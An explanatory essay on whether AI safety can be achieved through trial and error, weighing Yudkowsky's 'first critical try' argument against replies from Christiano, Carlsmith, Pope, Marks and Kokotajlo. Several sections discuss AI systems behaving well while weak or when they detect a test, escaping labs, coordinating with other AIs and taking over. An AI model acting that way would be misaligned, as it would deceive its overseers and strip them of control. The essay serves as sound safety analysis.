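# Can AI be made safe by trial and error? The objection and Yudkowsky's "first critical try" reply

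## The case for learning from mistakes, and what was said on Bankless

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, even when nobody can check what it is doing. When alignment fails in today's chatbots, the result is usually a bad answer or an unwanted action. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, an AI that would outperform all of humanity at every thinking task, because people might be unable to stop or correct it if it pursued the wrong goal.

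Most technologies became safe because people built them, watched them fail and fixed what had failed. Many people who work on AI expect to make it safe the same way. The industry's version is iterative deployment, in which a company releases AI systems in steps of growing capability and corrects the faults that turn up in use before taking the next step. The best-known critic of the idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment. He thinks trial and error will not work for superintelligence, because a bad enough failure would kill the people who would need to learn from it. The appeal to trial and error is probably the most natural objection to his warnings.

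### The objection in steps

It is easy to put the objection badly. "People have always muddled through" is a remark about luck as much as engineering, and it gives no reason to expect the luck to hold. A stronger version needs four premises:

1. Technologies become safe mainly through failure and repair, since engineers rarely foresee all the faults that matter.
2. AI capability arrives in steps, each small enough that the new system still resembles the last one.
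3. The faults that would be disastrous in a very capable system show up earlier in weaker ones, where they do limited damage.
4. Developers notice each fault and fix it before they take the next step.

If all four hold, whoever builds a superintelligence will be modestly extending a system whose dangerous faults people have already found and fixed.

The argument can hold even if alignment is hard, the first methods are wrong and companies are careless, as long as mistakes come to light while they do little harm. Reports of misbehaving chatbots are consistent with it, since they are to be expected if faults surface early.

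The historical premise has the most evidence behind it but supports the argument least, because it concerns other technologies. The argument depends mostly on the claim that weak AI systems fail in the same ways that strong ones would. The history of other machines can't settle that claim, though it can show how quickly people fix the faults they find.

### Steamboat boilers

American riverboats make a good test because historians can estimate both the deaths and the traffic. The boats' boilers often exploded, and the historian Louis Hunter estimated that the explosions killed about 3,270 people across the United States between 1816 and 1848. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compares those deaths with new estimates of how far people travelled, and traces how engineers and lawmakers responded.

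Lawmakers responded slowly to boiler explosions. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbor, killing 13 people. A bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers reached the House of Representatives but did not pass. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but each state could police only travel within its borders, which made the laws nearly useless, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. After the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst.

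The Institute's team ran experiments from 1831 to 1836, and even blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that the water in a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. But the Institute printed only 500 copies of the report, apart from serializing it in its own journal, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

Congress finally passed a law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, but the law was badly designed. An inspector's only income was the five dollars the boat's owner paid for each inspection, and Congress gave inspectors no criteria to apply. Langlois and colleagues found no effect of this law on explosions or deaths. Congress passed an effective law in 1852. It required inspectors to test every boiler once a year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and gave them the power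 to order changes and license engineers. In 1853 there were 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles, compared with the 0.0095 expected from the earlier trend.

That earlier trend was also downward, which supports the objection more than any other part of the story. Long before any useful regulation, mechanics were making boilers safer by small adjustments, often without understanding the physics. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, but the crew kept the fire going to save time. The water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Rivermen had noticed that low water went with explosions, though they could not have said why, and by about 1850 many boats carried a separate pump, called the "doctor", that kept working at the dock. In the yearly figures from Langlois and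 colleagues, deaths from explosions fell from an average of about 0.39 per million person-miles in 1825–1830 to about 0.03 in 1853–1860, while traffic grew more than fiftyfold.

So trial and error worked, but more than three thousand people died, and 28 years passed between the first federal bill and an effective law. Boilers kept exploding after 1852. The *Sultana* exploded in 1865 and killed more than a thousand people. A company that insured and inspected boilers opened a year later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its first code for testing them in 1884, according to Design World. The insurer still counted 365 boiler explosions across the country in 1897.

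Circumstances also helped the rivermen. The *Moselle* disaster was terrible, but every other boat on the river kept running, and plenty of engineers were left to think about what had gone wrong. The engine's design had also more or less settled by the end of the 1830s. Langlois and colleagues point out that a settled design lets improvement proceed steadily. What a mechanic learned from one boiler was likely to be true of the next.

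### Two modern defenses

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It also cites steamboats, listing them with mining, meatpacking and early aviation among the industries in which companies competed by skimping on safety until regulators made them bear the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is the same general kind of technology as electricity or the internet, and that it will spread over decades, giving institutions time to adjust.

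Narayanan and Kapoor define a misaligned AI as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user, and they think the ordinary process of adoption will weed such systems out. Before anyone lets an AI make consequential decisions, it "would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts". Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would respond with "immediate shutdown and redesign". They argue that organizations adopt technology this way as a matter of course, not by luck.

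Their main example of this process is self-driving cars. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in hours by playing against itself. Cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, which improved the driving further. But this took over two decades, because safety limited how much bigger each round could be than the last. Companies that hurried did worse. Cruise, for example, lost its license and fell behind Waymo, its more cautious rival.

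Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that testing misses things. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing the tool had partly relied on doctors having already spotted the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains why hospitals and other high-stakes users adopt complex AI slowly. The case also fits the objection well, because a serious fault came to light in a narrow and replaceable system, although the patients whose sepsis it missed were harmed.

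Narayanan and Kapoor locate the risks of AI mainly in its deployment and much less in its development, so their safeguard operates when an organization decides whether to trust a system with something important. If a system could do great harm from inside the laboratory that trained it, that decision would come too late. They deny that this will happen, because they reject scenarios of sudden takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. People who expect superintelligence therefore can't rely on all of this defense. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and argues that the resulting systems would make such reassurances irrelevant.

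OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fully expects superintelligence and still defends trial and error. It set out its reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment* in early March 2025. OpenAI once pictured the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, as a single moment when toy systems would give way to world-changing ones. In that case, it reasoned, people could only practice for the moment by treating current systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did when it at first declined to release its early language model GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous world", it argues, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

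OpenAI had proposed this idea before. *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommended releasing weaker systems first, to depend as little as possible on having "one shot to get it right" and to let society work out what it wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". This is very close to the claim that faults show up first in weaker systems. It also shows that OpenAI was concerned about having only one attempt and saw iterative deployment as a way to avoid that.

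OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and warned against assuming that current training methods will produce aligned systems by default. It was firmer in *AI progress and recommendations*, where it took it as obvious that no one should deploy a superintelligent system without first being able to align and control it robustly. This is slightly at odds with learning from each release, because developers would have to know that their methods work before the release that matters most. Iteration might well get them to that point, but the policy does not explain how they could tell that it had.

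Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history, as Fortune (2025) reported. He also thought the March statement tilted the company towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The case for learning from mistakes assumes that developers fix each fault before moving on, but a developer who waits for proof of danger may move on first. OpenAI has kept to the policy, and *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a pause over faults found in limited use reinforced the company's belief in it.

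### What the Bankless hosts asked

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman host *Bankless*, a podcast about cryptocurrency. They interviewed Yudkowsky in an episode released on 20 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out. They had planned to move from AI to crypto, but dropped the plan when he told them he expected AI to kill everyone.

Neither host said during the episode that engineers would iterate and fix their mistakes, though people tend to remember the hosts raising this trial-and-error objection and Yudkowsky refuting it. Adams came closest when he asked whether Yudkowsky's view was the consensus, why other smart people in the field were not as alarmed, and whether Yudkowsky could "steel-man their arguments", that is, give them in their best form.

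Yudkowsky, the guest, then gave both the objection from trial and error and his reply to it, within a minute or so of each other. He said that new fields start with optimists, who try things, fail, and slowly learn why the problem is hard. AI itself had followed this pattern. Its founders hoped in the 1950s to make substantial progress with ten researchers in two months, and the work took about seventy years. He said people could solve alignment the same way if they had unlimited retries, but that they would not have them.

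Adams also asked questions that used history differently. He observed that the world had had nuclear weapons since the 1940s and had not destroyed itself. In a follow-up session of audience questions for Yudkowsky, Adams relayed the complaint that every generation believes it is the last. These are arguments that the danger is smaller than it looks or that people can control it. The trial-and-error argument can accept that the danger is real, since it relies on people meeting the danger in small doses.

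Hoffman spoke in the same follow-up session, and said he felt he was by then in "the bargaining phase" of grief. He asked how much room Yudkowsky left for a solution that nobody could yet see, and called this a bet on human ingenuity. He said AI had not taken over the world yet, there was still time, and "human ingenuity will be able to fill that gap". This is probably the remark people have in mind when they credit the hosts with the objection. It shares the objection's confidence that the remaining years will be enough, but Hoffman said nothing about weaker systems failing first or about anyone learning from the failures. A bet on ingenuity could succeed just as well if one person had a good idea just by thinking.

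Neither host claimed to be an authority. Towards the end of the main episode, Adams compared himself to a patient with a terminal diagnosis and asked which other doctors he should consult. Yudkowsky named Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback, as the person who disagreed and had a coherent technical view.

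## Yudkowsky's reply that a failed superintelligence allows no second attempt

Yudkowsky accepts much of the case for trial and error, but he thinks it does not hold for a system whose failure could kill everyone.

### How the argument runs

The argument starts from the claim that someone will eventually build an AI system, or a group of them, capable of killing everyone. People will need a method to prevent this, but they can't develop it by experimenting on the dangerous system, because a failed experiment would kill them. All their evidence must therefore come from systems too weak to do such harm. Yudkowsky adds that the weak systems and the dangerous one will differ in ways that affect whether the method works. If so, the method could fail the first time it is used on a dangerous system, even if it had passed every earlier test, and a bad enough failure would leave no one alive to try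 again.

Yudkowsky is disputing the objection's claim that disastrous faults show up early, in systems where they do little harm. The Franklin Institute's engineers could burst boilers in a quarry and write up what they saw, but nobody can do the same with an AI that is able to kill everyone.

The argument combines two ideas. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, separated them in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay about the problem. A *critical try* is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. A *first try* is an attempt that differs from all earlier ones in ways that affect the outcome, and an attempt can be more or less of a first try. The first rocket to reach orbit is very much a first try, because it encounters a vacuum and weightlessness that no earlier rocket had encountered. A capsule identical to ten that have already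 taken astronauts to the space station and back is barely one, because only the passengers are new.

An attempt can be a first try without being critical. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused many deaths, but the United States survived to work out what had gone wrong. Yudkowsky's argument applies only to an attempt that is both new and critical. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), ties the argument to the first moment, if one ever comes, when AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

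One commenter complained that every extinction is irreversible, so calling AI a one-shot problem adds nothing to calling it an extinction risk. Another reader replied using one of the commenter's own examples, an asteroid. If people spot an asteroid early enough, they can send a second mission to deflect it if the first fails, so they are mainly limited by time. Launching a superintelligence is different because the launch itself may prevent any later attempt.

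### From *AGI Ruin* to *Irretrievability*

Yudkowsky's most compact statement of the argument is point 3 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster published in June 2022 on the website of MIRI, the institute he co-founded. He wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence. One of his examples of a "dangerous" system is one smart enough to get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself there. He attributed nearly all of the danger to the need to succeed on that first try.

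The same list explains why he expects tests on weak systems to mislead. A more intelligent system has more options, so new problems can appear and old ones can return after developers have patched them. One such problem is a system that changes its outward behavior to look more aligned than it is. He guessed that this deception is about average in how early it appears. From that guess, he reasoned that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after deception does.

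Developers could try to produce the late problems early, in the laboratory. *AGI Ruin* says this would help only if they correctly predict all the dangerous problems, produce them in weak systems, and find solutions that still work on strong ones. Yudkowsky also thought developers could not avoid the critical try by sticking to weak systems. He expected that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too, and that a weak system could not stop them.

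On *Bankless* in 2023, Yudkowsky expanded on his remark about retries by imagining that people had "unlimited free retries and 50 years" (*Full Transcript*). In his story, the first team of optimists destroys the world, and everyone concludes that the problem is harder than it looked. The next team tries another clever idea and destroys the world again. Eventually researchers notice that training a system towards one goal can leave it with a different goal inside, and they start to ask whether they need a completely different way of building AI. After fifty years, they have an aligned AI. He used the figure loosely, since he said about seventy years a moment later and *AGI Ruin* gives a hundred, but the argument doesn't depend much on the exact number.

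On 4 May 2026 Yudkowsky wrote at length about this again in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and "oneshotness" is his word for the fact that nobody can undo or retry a bad enough failure. He suggests calling it irretrievability instead, because he thinks many people who work on AI safety have misunderstood "one shot" for years and had motives to do so. He is very rude about them, but the essay makes clearer what he is not saying.

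### What he does not claim

Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible. *AGI Ruin* imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains the simple ideas that really work, and he thinks people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also does not ask for proof of safety, and said in 2022 that he would accept a powerful and useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The 2026 essay adds that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe.

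He also grants that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, but he claims they will not learn enough. Paul Christiano and others accuse him of moving from this to the stronger claim that people can learn nothing beforehand.

The argument does not require an instant takeover, though Yudkowsky has described one. In *AGI Ruin* he said that losing to a superintelligence would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. A slower disaster would be just as final if people could not understand it and rebuild their defenses while it was under way. What matters is the disaster's speed relative to their response, so one lasting years could still leave time to act.

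### Two space probes and a line of forts

The 2026 essay rests mostly on three historical cases. One is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its engineers had foreseen problems like this and built the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA never regained contact.

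Yudkowsky argues that a repair channel helps only with faults that leave the channel working. Viking 1 was still on Mars, where nobody could repair it by hand. He compares its radio link to an airplane's wings, which hold the airplane up without making it weightless. The corresponding fault in AI would be in the monitoring or shutdown system that people rely on to correct everything else. AI may be the worse case, since a misaligned system could have a reason to cause that fault.

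NASA launched Mars Observer in 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it after 330 days, shortly before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidizer vapors, which built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test a probe in a centrifuge and a vacuum chamber, but they could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people train or test a system and those in which they use it. The probe failed even though NASA understood the relevant physics almost perfectly, and Yudkowsky thinks developers understand the insides of current AI models far less well.

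The third case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. They would have been a great success in the First World War. French planners left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they expected a German army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would leave time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster, and France fell. Yudkowsky's two lessons are that experience of the last war had made the planners confident about things that were no longer true, and that by the time they found out, the war was lost.

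A commenter who had read the historian Bret Devereaux thought this account repeated a popular mistake about the forts. France meant them to push the fighting into Belgium, where its army would meet the Germans in one great battle. The forts did that, but the army lost the battle. On the commenter's reading, the error was in the wider plan rather than the forts, but France still had no chance to revise the plan after it failed.

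Yudkowsky also uses the war to explain a "fallacy of composition", the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. He imagines a French official arguing that the country has more than one try because its soldiers will get many tries at shooting Germans. A shoe company can likewise redesign its shoe many times, but it usually gets one chance to succeed before the money runs out. Repairing a thousand faults in chatbots does not give developers a second chance with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky also counts plans for surviving a failure as part of the single attempt. If several superintelligences are supposed to restrain one another and that arrangement breaks down, people do not get another try.

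### Ten dollars and a billion

Yudkowsky thinks an AI, unlike a leaking valve, may behave differently when it is being tested. In his example, lending someone ten dollars won't reveal whether they would be honest with a billion, because they can work out which sum is worth stealing, even if they get no cleverer in between. An AI that reasoned correctly would know if it was too weak to take over, and would then have reason to behave well for the time being, whatever its goals were.

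Kokotajlo makes a similar point by imagining a space capsule whose software has a variable that records whether the current flight is a test. The variable affects much of what the capsule does, and nobody can read the code. Engineers would learn very little from its test flights. Current AI models often recognize that they may be in a test.

Honest borrowers also repay ten dollars, so the example shows only that a small loan fails to separate honest people from patient thieves. It gives no reason to think most borrowers are thieves. Yudkowsky's pessimism about what an AI would want comes mainly from a separate view, that nobody knows how to reliably train a chosen goal into a system. Someone could accept everything he says about testing and still think the first dangerous system will probably turn out well.

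### Are the cases fair?

Yudkowsky chose these three cases, all of them failures. As one commenter noted, if engineers had prevented any of them, he would have used another. A former aerospace engineer offered a fairer sample, the record of cubesats, which are very small satellites made from off-the-shelf parts. Up to about 2009, roughly half of those that reached space never made contact or lost it within days. The failure rate later dropped to about 20%, partly because builders could buy parts that had already flown, which made their attempts less new. Those rates are high for a fairly easy task in space, but failure was far from certain.

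The Maginot Line raises another difficulty, since Germany also had only one attempt and succeeded. Both sides in a war usually have only one attempt, and one of them usually wins, so having a single attempt can't be enough to make failure likely. The commenter who raised this objection said it matters more how closely safe tests resemble the real situation and how hard the problem is. A country at war only has to blunder less than its enemy. The essay discusses tests at length, but it argues that alignment is hard mostly by comparing AI developers to alchemists and their project to a contagious virus that cures aging. These comparisons probably won't persuade readers who don't already think alignment is very hard.

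Another reader asked whether a rogue AI would also have only one attempt at taking over. Some replied that a much more intelligent system would hardly need a second, as an adult needs only one game of chess to beat a baby. Others thought that an AI whose attempt went unnoticed could try again, or that people might die even if the takeover failed. These replies fit a superintelligence better than the systems that come just before it. If weaker AIs make clumsy attempts and people catch them, those attempts are the survivable failures that the case for trial and error depends on.

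### How the risk adds up over several tries

Kokotajlo expects more than one critical try. He pictures each generation of AI systems building the next, while people matter less and less to the process, and an aligned generation might still build a misaligned one. If there were only one critical try, and developers were no more over-optimistic than people usually are, he would put the chance of success at about two thirds.

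Now suppose there are two independent tries, each with a one-third chance of failure. The chance that both succeed is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the chance of at least one failure is 5/9, or about 56%. For *n* tries, it is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which first exceeds 85% at five tries.

Independence here means that surviving one try doesn't change the odds of surviving the next. That is a strong assumption, because the tries would have a lot in common. At the other extreme, a single unknown fact, such as whether an alignment method works, might determine the outcome of every try. The total risk would then stay at one third no matter how many tries there were.

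An intermediate case is probably more realistic. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, so that no try fails, or hard, so that each try fails two times in three. A single try still carries a one-third risk, but the total risk over repeated tries can never exceed one half, because there is no risk if alignment is easy.

| Number of critical tries | Independent tries | Even odds of easy or hard | One fact settles every try |
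|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 44% | 33% |
| 3 | 70% | 48% | 33% |
| 5 | 87% | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% | 33% |

The risk could also change from one try to the next. People who survived one try would have experience and perhaps a trustworthy AI to help them, which should make the next try safer. But the next system would be more capable, and they might have less time to prepare for it.

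One commenter considered an endless series of independent tries, where survival depends on how fast the risk of failure falls. If the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, failure is certain eventually, because their sum grows without limit. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of never failing is 1/2. Kokotajlo expects the series to end when some generation of AIs finds an alignment method that works for all later ones.

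His own estimate is higher than the two-try figure. He puts the chance of failure at about 80% or 90% if companies keep racing, because they also work in secret, understand their systems poorly and fear what happens if a rival gets there first. His overall estimate of doom is lower, since governments might agree on rules that slow development. These numbers are all judgments, and he says he has no good way to calculate them.

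### Making a try less new or less critical

Kokotajlo's comment ends with two remedies. Developers can make a try less new by first running large tests in conditions very close to the real ones, using some technique to keep the AI from recognizing them as tests. They can make it less critical by adding layers of monitoring and backup, and by paying AIs to cooperate, so that a misaligned system does limited damage and people can try again.

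The essay describes problems with both remedies. A realistic test has to convince an AI that it has the billion dollars when it has only ten dollars, and monitoring can break as Viking's radio link did. One commenter thought interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one by catching the problem early. Someone replied that a company might catch the problem and carry on anyway because a competitor was close behind.

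More time would help with all of this. In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In their scenario, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AIs rapidly build ever more capable AIs. People then spend a cautious decade solving alignment while keeping the process reversible.

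## The answers of those who expect earlier systems to teach enough

Most researchers who answer Yudkowsky accept that people will face at least one critical try. They disagree with him about how much people can learn from earlier AI systems before then.

### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). His first complaint is that Yudkowsky often switches between two claims. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. The difference matters because he thinks it is incredibly hard to solve a scientific problem without experiments and failures to learn from. Still, he sees no guarantee that people can solve alignment, because they work on it for its importance, whereas researchers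 in other fields often pick problems that are just out of reach.

Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky's disaster stories feature an AI far smarter than it needs to be to kill everyone. The first AI able to do it would probably be weaker. If it weren't, people would already have aligned systems almost as capable. Either way, the critical try would be less new than Yudkowsky suggests.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky replies that he never told anyone to ignore earlier AIs and work from theory alone. He blames this idea on people who misunderstood the purpose of the mathematical papers that MIRI published around 2015. His defenders in the comments added that the question is whether people will learn enough from earlier AIs, not whether they will learn anything. One of them imagined Alice asking whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings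 to cover the rent. Bob would be missing the point if he accused her of downplaying the importance of selling paintings.

Another reader checked *AGI Ruin* to see whether Yudkowsky had made the stronger claim. Yudkowsky writes there that people can gather all sorts of information beforehand, but he is extremely negative about its value. The reader called Christiano's version a mild exaggeration and scored it "25% strawman". That seems about right, but it doesn't settle how much information is enough.

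Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, had made a related complaint in 2022, when he was a graduate student in mathematics. He thought that talk of a first critical try downplayed the value of trial and error on the tries that aren't critical. In a May 2026 comment on *Irretrievability*, he restated his view, arguing that each level of AI capability carries some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe and that work done with weaker AIs can change that chance substantially. This work includes alignment research, making the world harder to attack, and getting weaker AIs to do useful research. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the next ones. After a limited number of rounds, either there is a catastrophe or people hand over to AIs that can manage the rest.

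The total risk depends heavily on how much preparation reduces the risk in each round. In an invented example with three independent rounds, each with a one-third risk of catastrophe if people don't prepare, the total risk is about 70%. If preparation cuts the risk in each round to one in ten, the total falls to about 27%, but if the risk in each round falls only to one in four, the total is still about 58%. Marks gives no figures, and he thinks Yudkowsky's essay doesn't help settle them.

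A commenter who mostly sides with Yudkowsky explained why small steps might not help. If someone fears that a bomb will ignite the atmosphere, testing one a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful would not help. Early steps have to make later ones less dangerous somehow. Christiano and Marks both suggested how this could happen with AI. Systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, so developers could catch some of the attempts and learn from them. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's guess that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems appear after deception does, but those later problems would arise in systems that were better at hiding them.

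### From safe tests to dangerous situations

Joe Carlsmith argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that having only one try isn't worrying in itself. His example is a sip from a new bottle of water, which would be fatal if the water were poisoned. People drink it anyway because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing. They do this by working in similar situations where less is at stake, until they have good reason to be confident. Carlsmith thinks the main worry about AI is that people can't prepare for it this way, and he points out that this claim needs its own argument.

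In a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to judge from harmless tests whether an AI would turn down a real chance to take over. Such judgments about people can be reliable. Carlsmith, for example, is quite confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him, though Bob has never had the chance.

Yudkowsky gives a less encouraging example in *Irretrievability*. The philosophers of a Greek city try to choose a trustworthy dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy knows they are watching, and bigger people hit him when he misbehaves. By the time he rules the city, his brain will have changed and nobody will be able to punish him. Bob is easier to trust than the boy partly because Bob is already an adult, and Carlsmith knows a lot about how adults treat their friends. Developers know much less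 about a new kind of AI.

Carlsmith agrees that AI is harder than Bob, and gives five reasons:

1. Developers may be unable to tell whether an AI is behaving well, for example whether it is being honest about a subject they don't understand.
2. They may recognize bad behavior and still fail to train it away. Users can still trick chatbots into breaking their rules, even though the companies know what they want the chatbots to do.
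3. Some harmless tests aren't available. Nobody can yet observe how an AI would behave if it were much smarter, and tasks that take months are too slow to use for much training.
4. The AI may actively work against the tests.
5. Developers don't understand how the AI reaches its decisions.

There are also fewer safe ways to test AIs as they improve. A system good enough at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

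Developers can test an AI much faster and more extensively than psychologists can test people. They can put it through a vast number of situations at computer speed, change how they train it, and repeat the tests. If they can get it to follow instructions in safe situations and keep it from faking good behavior, Carlsmith thinks the remaining step becomes much easier, though he doesn't claim to know how to complete it. He also warns that an AI that sometimes lies or cheats won't necessarily try to take over the world as soon as it can.

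### Rockets, passwords and neural networks

Yudkowsky often compares alignment to rocketry and computer security, where a small mistake can ruin everything. He said on *Bankless* (*Full Transcript*) that anyone building the first rocket ever will be wrong about something, and that it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, rejected both comparisons in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, loses little performance if someone swaps two neighboring layers. Developers can often double a model's size without changing anything else, and it works fine. A rocket would explode if its engineers made similar changes to the fuel tanks.

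Pope also objects to the idea that experience turns optimists into pessimists. Theorists used to expect very large networks to memorize their training data and fail on anything new, and they changed their minds only when the networks worked. So machine learning has produced at least one surprise of the kind that Yudkowsky thought unlikely for rockets. But it concerned what networks can do. A model can keep working after its layers are swapped and still have the wrong goals, so these examples are weaker evidence about alignment.

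Pope's argument about security is more relevant. If a defense blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will study it and soon get around it, but nobody does this to a training method. The procedure that adjusts a network during training doesn't change itself to defeat the developers, so Pope thinks a method that produced good values 99% of the time would be very close to a full solution. He grants that a bad enough failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI, but says an AI that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with today's research.

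This holds until an AI can recognize what its developers are testing for and has a reason to mislead them. After that, developers could no longer trust the 99% figure, because the AI might have faked some of the successes. Even if the risk really were 1% per try, it would add up to nearly 10% over ten independent critical tries. That is still far lower than the risk Yudkowsky expects, so Pope's argument would matter a great deal if developers could confirm the 99% figure.

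### Last tries, deadlines and asteroids

One critic thinks "last try" would be a better name than "first try". The first general AI systems were much too weak to disempower anyone, and their successors have improved in steps. The critic expects that by the time a system could be fatal, people will have tried to align many others and learned from the results. AIs will also have done much of the work of building that system, so the attempt would hardly be humanity's own.

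Yudkowsky can accept most of this, because the last try in a long series can still differ from the earlier ones in the ways that matter. Another commenter replied that forecasters usually learn something from similar cases, and that anyone who expects one future step to be crucially different from all earlier ones should have to argue for it.

People also have to act on what they learn from earlier failures. On *Bankless*, Yudkowsky complained that health agencies seemed to have learned very little for next time from COVID-19, even though it had killed a million people. He didn't expect a much larger warning from AI, predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed one million people.

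The commenter who asked whether every extinction risk is a one-shot problem was also unsure what counts as a first try. He asked whether deflecting a small asteroid before a large one arrives would count. If so, he said, he might as well call GPT-2, in 2019, the first try at surviving AI.

The replies distinguished a deadline from a critical try. An asteroid normally sets only a deadline, since a failed mission doesn't prevent the next one. But if people instead build a shield close to Earth, the shield is a critical try, because they can't find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives, and by then it is too late to build another.

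Asteroid deflection is easier than AI safety in other ways. With enough warning, engineers could practice on harmless asteroids, and the lessons would probably carry over well, because an asteroid's path is predictable and unaffected by the practice. Several teams could also try to deflect the same asteroid, and only one would need to succeed. If several teams are building superintelligence, the fastest may determine what happens to everyone, even if a slower team has a safer design.

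Yudkowsky accepted that an asteroid due very soon would be a one-shot problem, so he sometimes uses the term for deadlines too. He expects AI to involve both a deadline and a critical try, because he thinks rivals will soon catch up with the leading developer. An agreement to slow down could remove the deadline, but launching a superintelligence would still be a critical try, however long people had waited, unless they had used the time to find a way to survive a failure.

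### AIs that restrain one another

Carlsmith thinks people might avoid some critical tries. He ties each one to a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which one or more AIs could disempower humanity if they tried. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | Can people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
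| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Possibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over by working together, and is able to coordinate | Harder, but people could rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | People would be disempowered if a set of AIs all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication between the AIs isn't enough |
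| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a longer period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have more time to notice and correct each case |

AIs can have a correlation advantage without knowing about one another. One might escape from a laboratory and copy itself onto servers, and another might later do the same in a different country. If the escapes were six months apart, people might regain control before the second. Their chances would be much worse if the escapes were only days apart, which could happen if a war gave many AIs an opportunity at once.

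The obvious way to prevent a unilateral advantage is to use other AIs to guard against it. Ryan Sean Adams asked on *Bankless* why people couldn't build lots of good AIs to fight a bad one. Yudkowsky replied, "Nobody knows how to create any good AIs at all" (*Full Transcript*).

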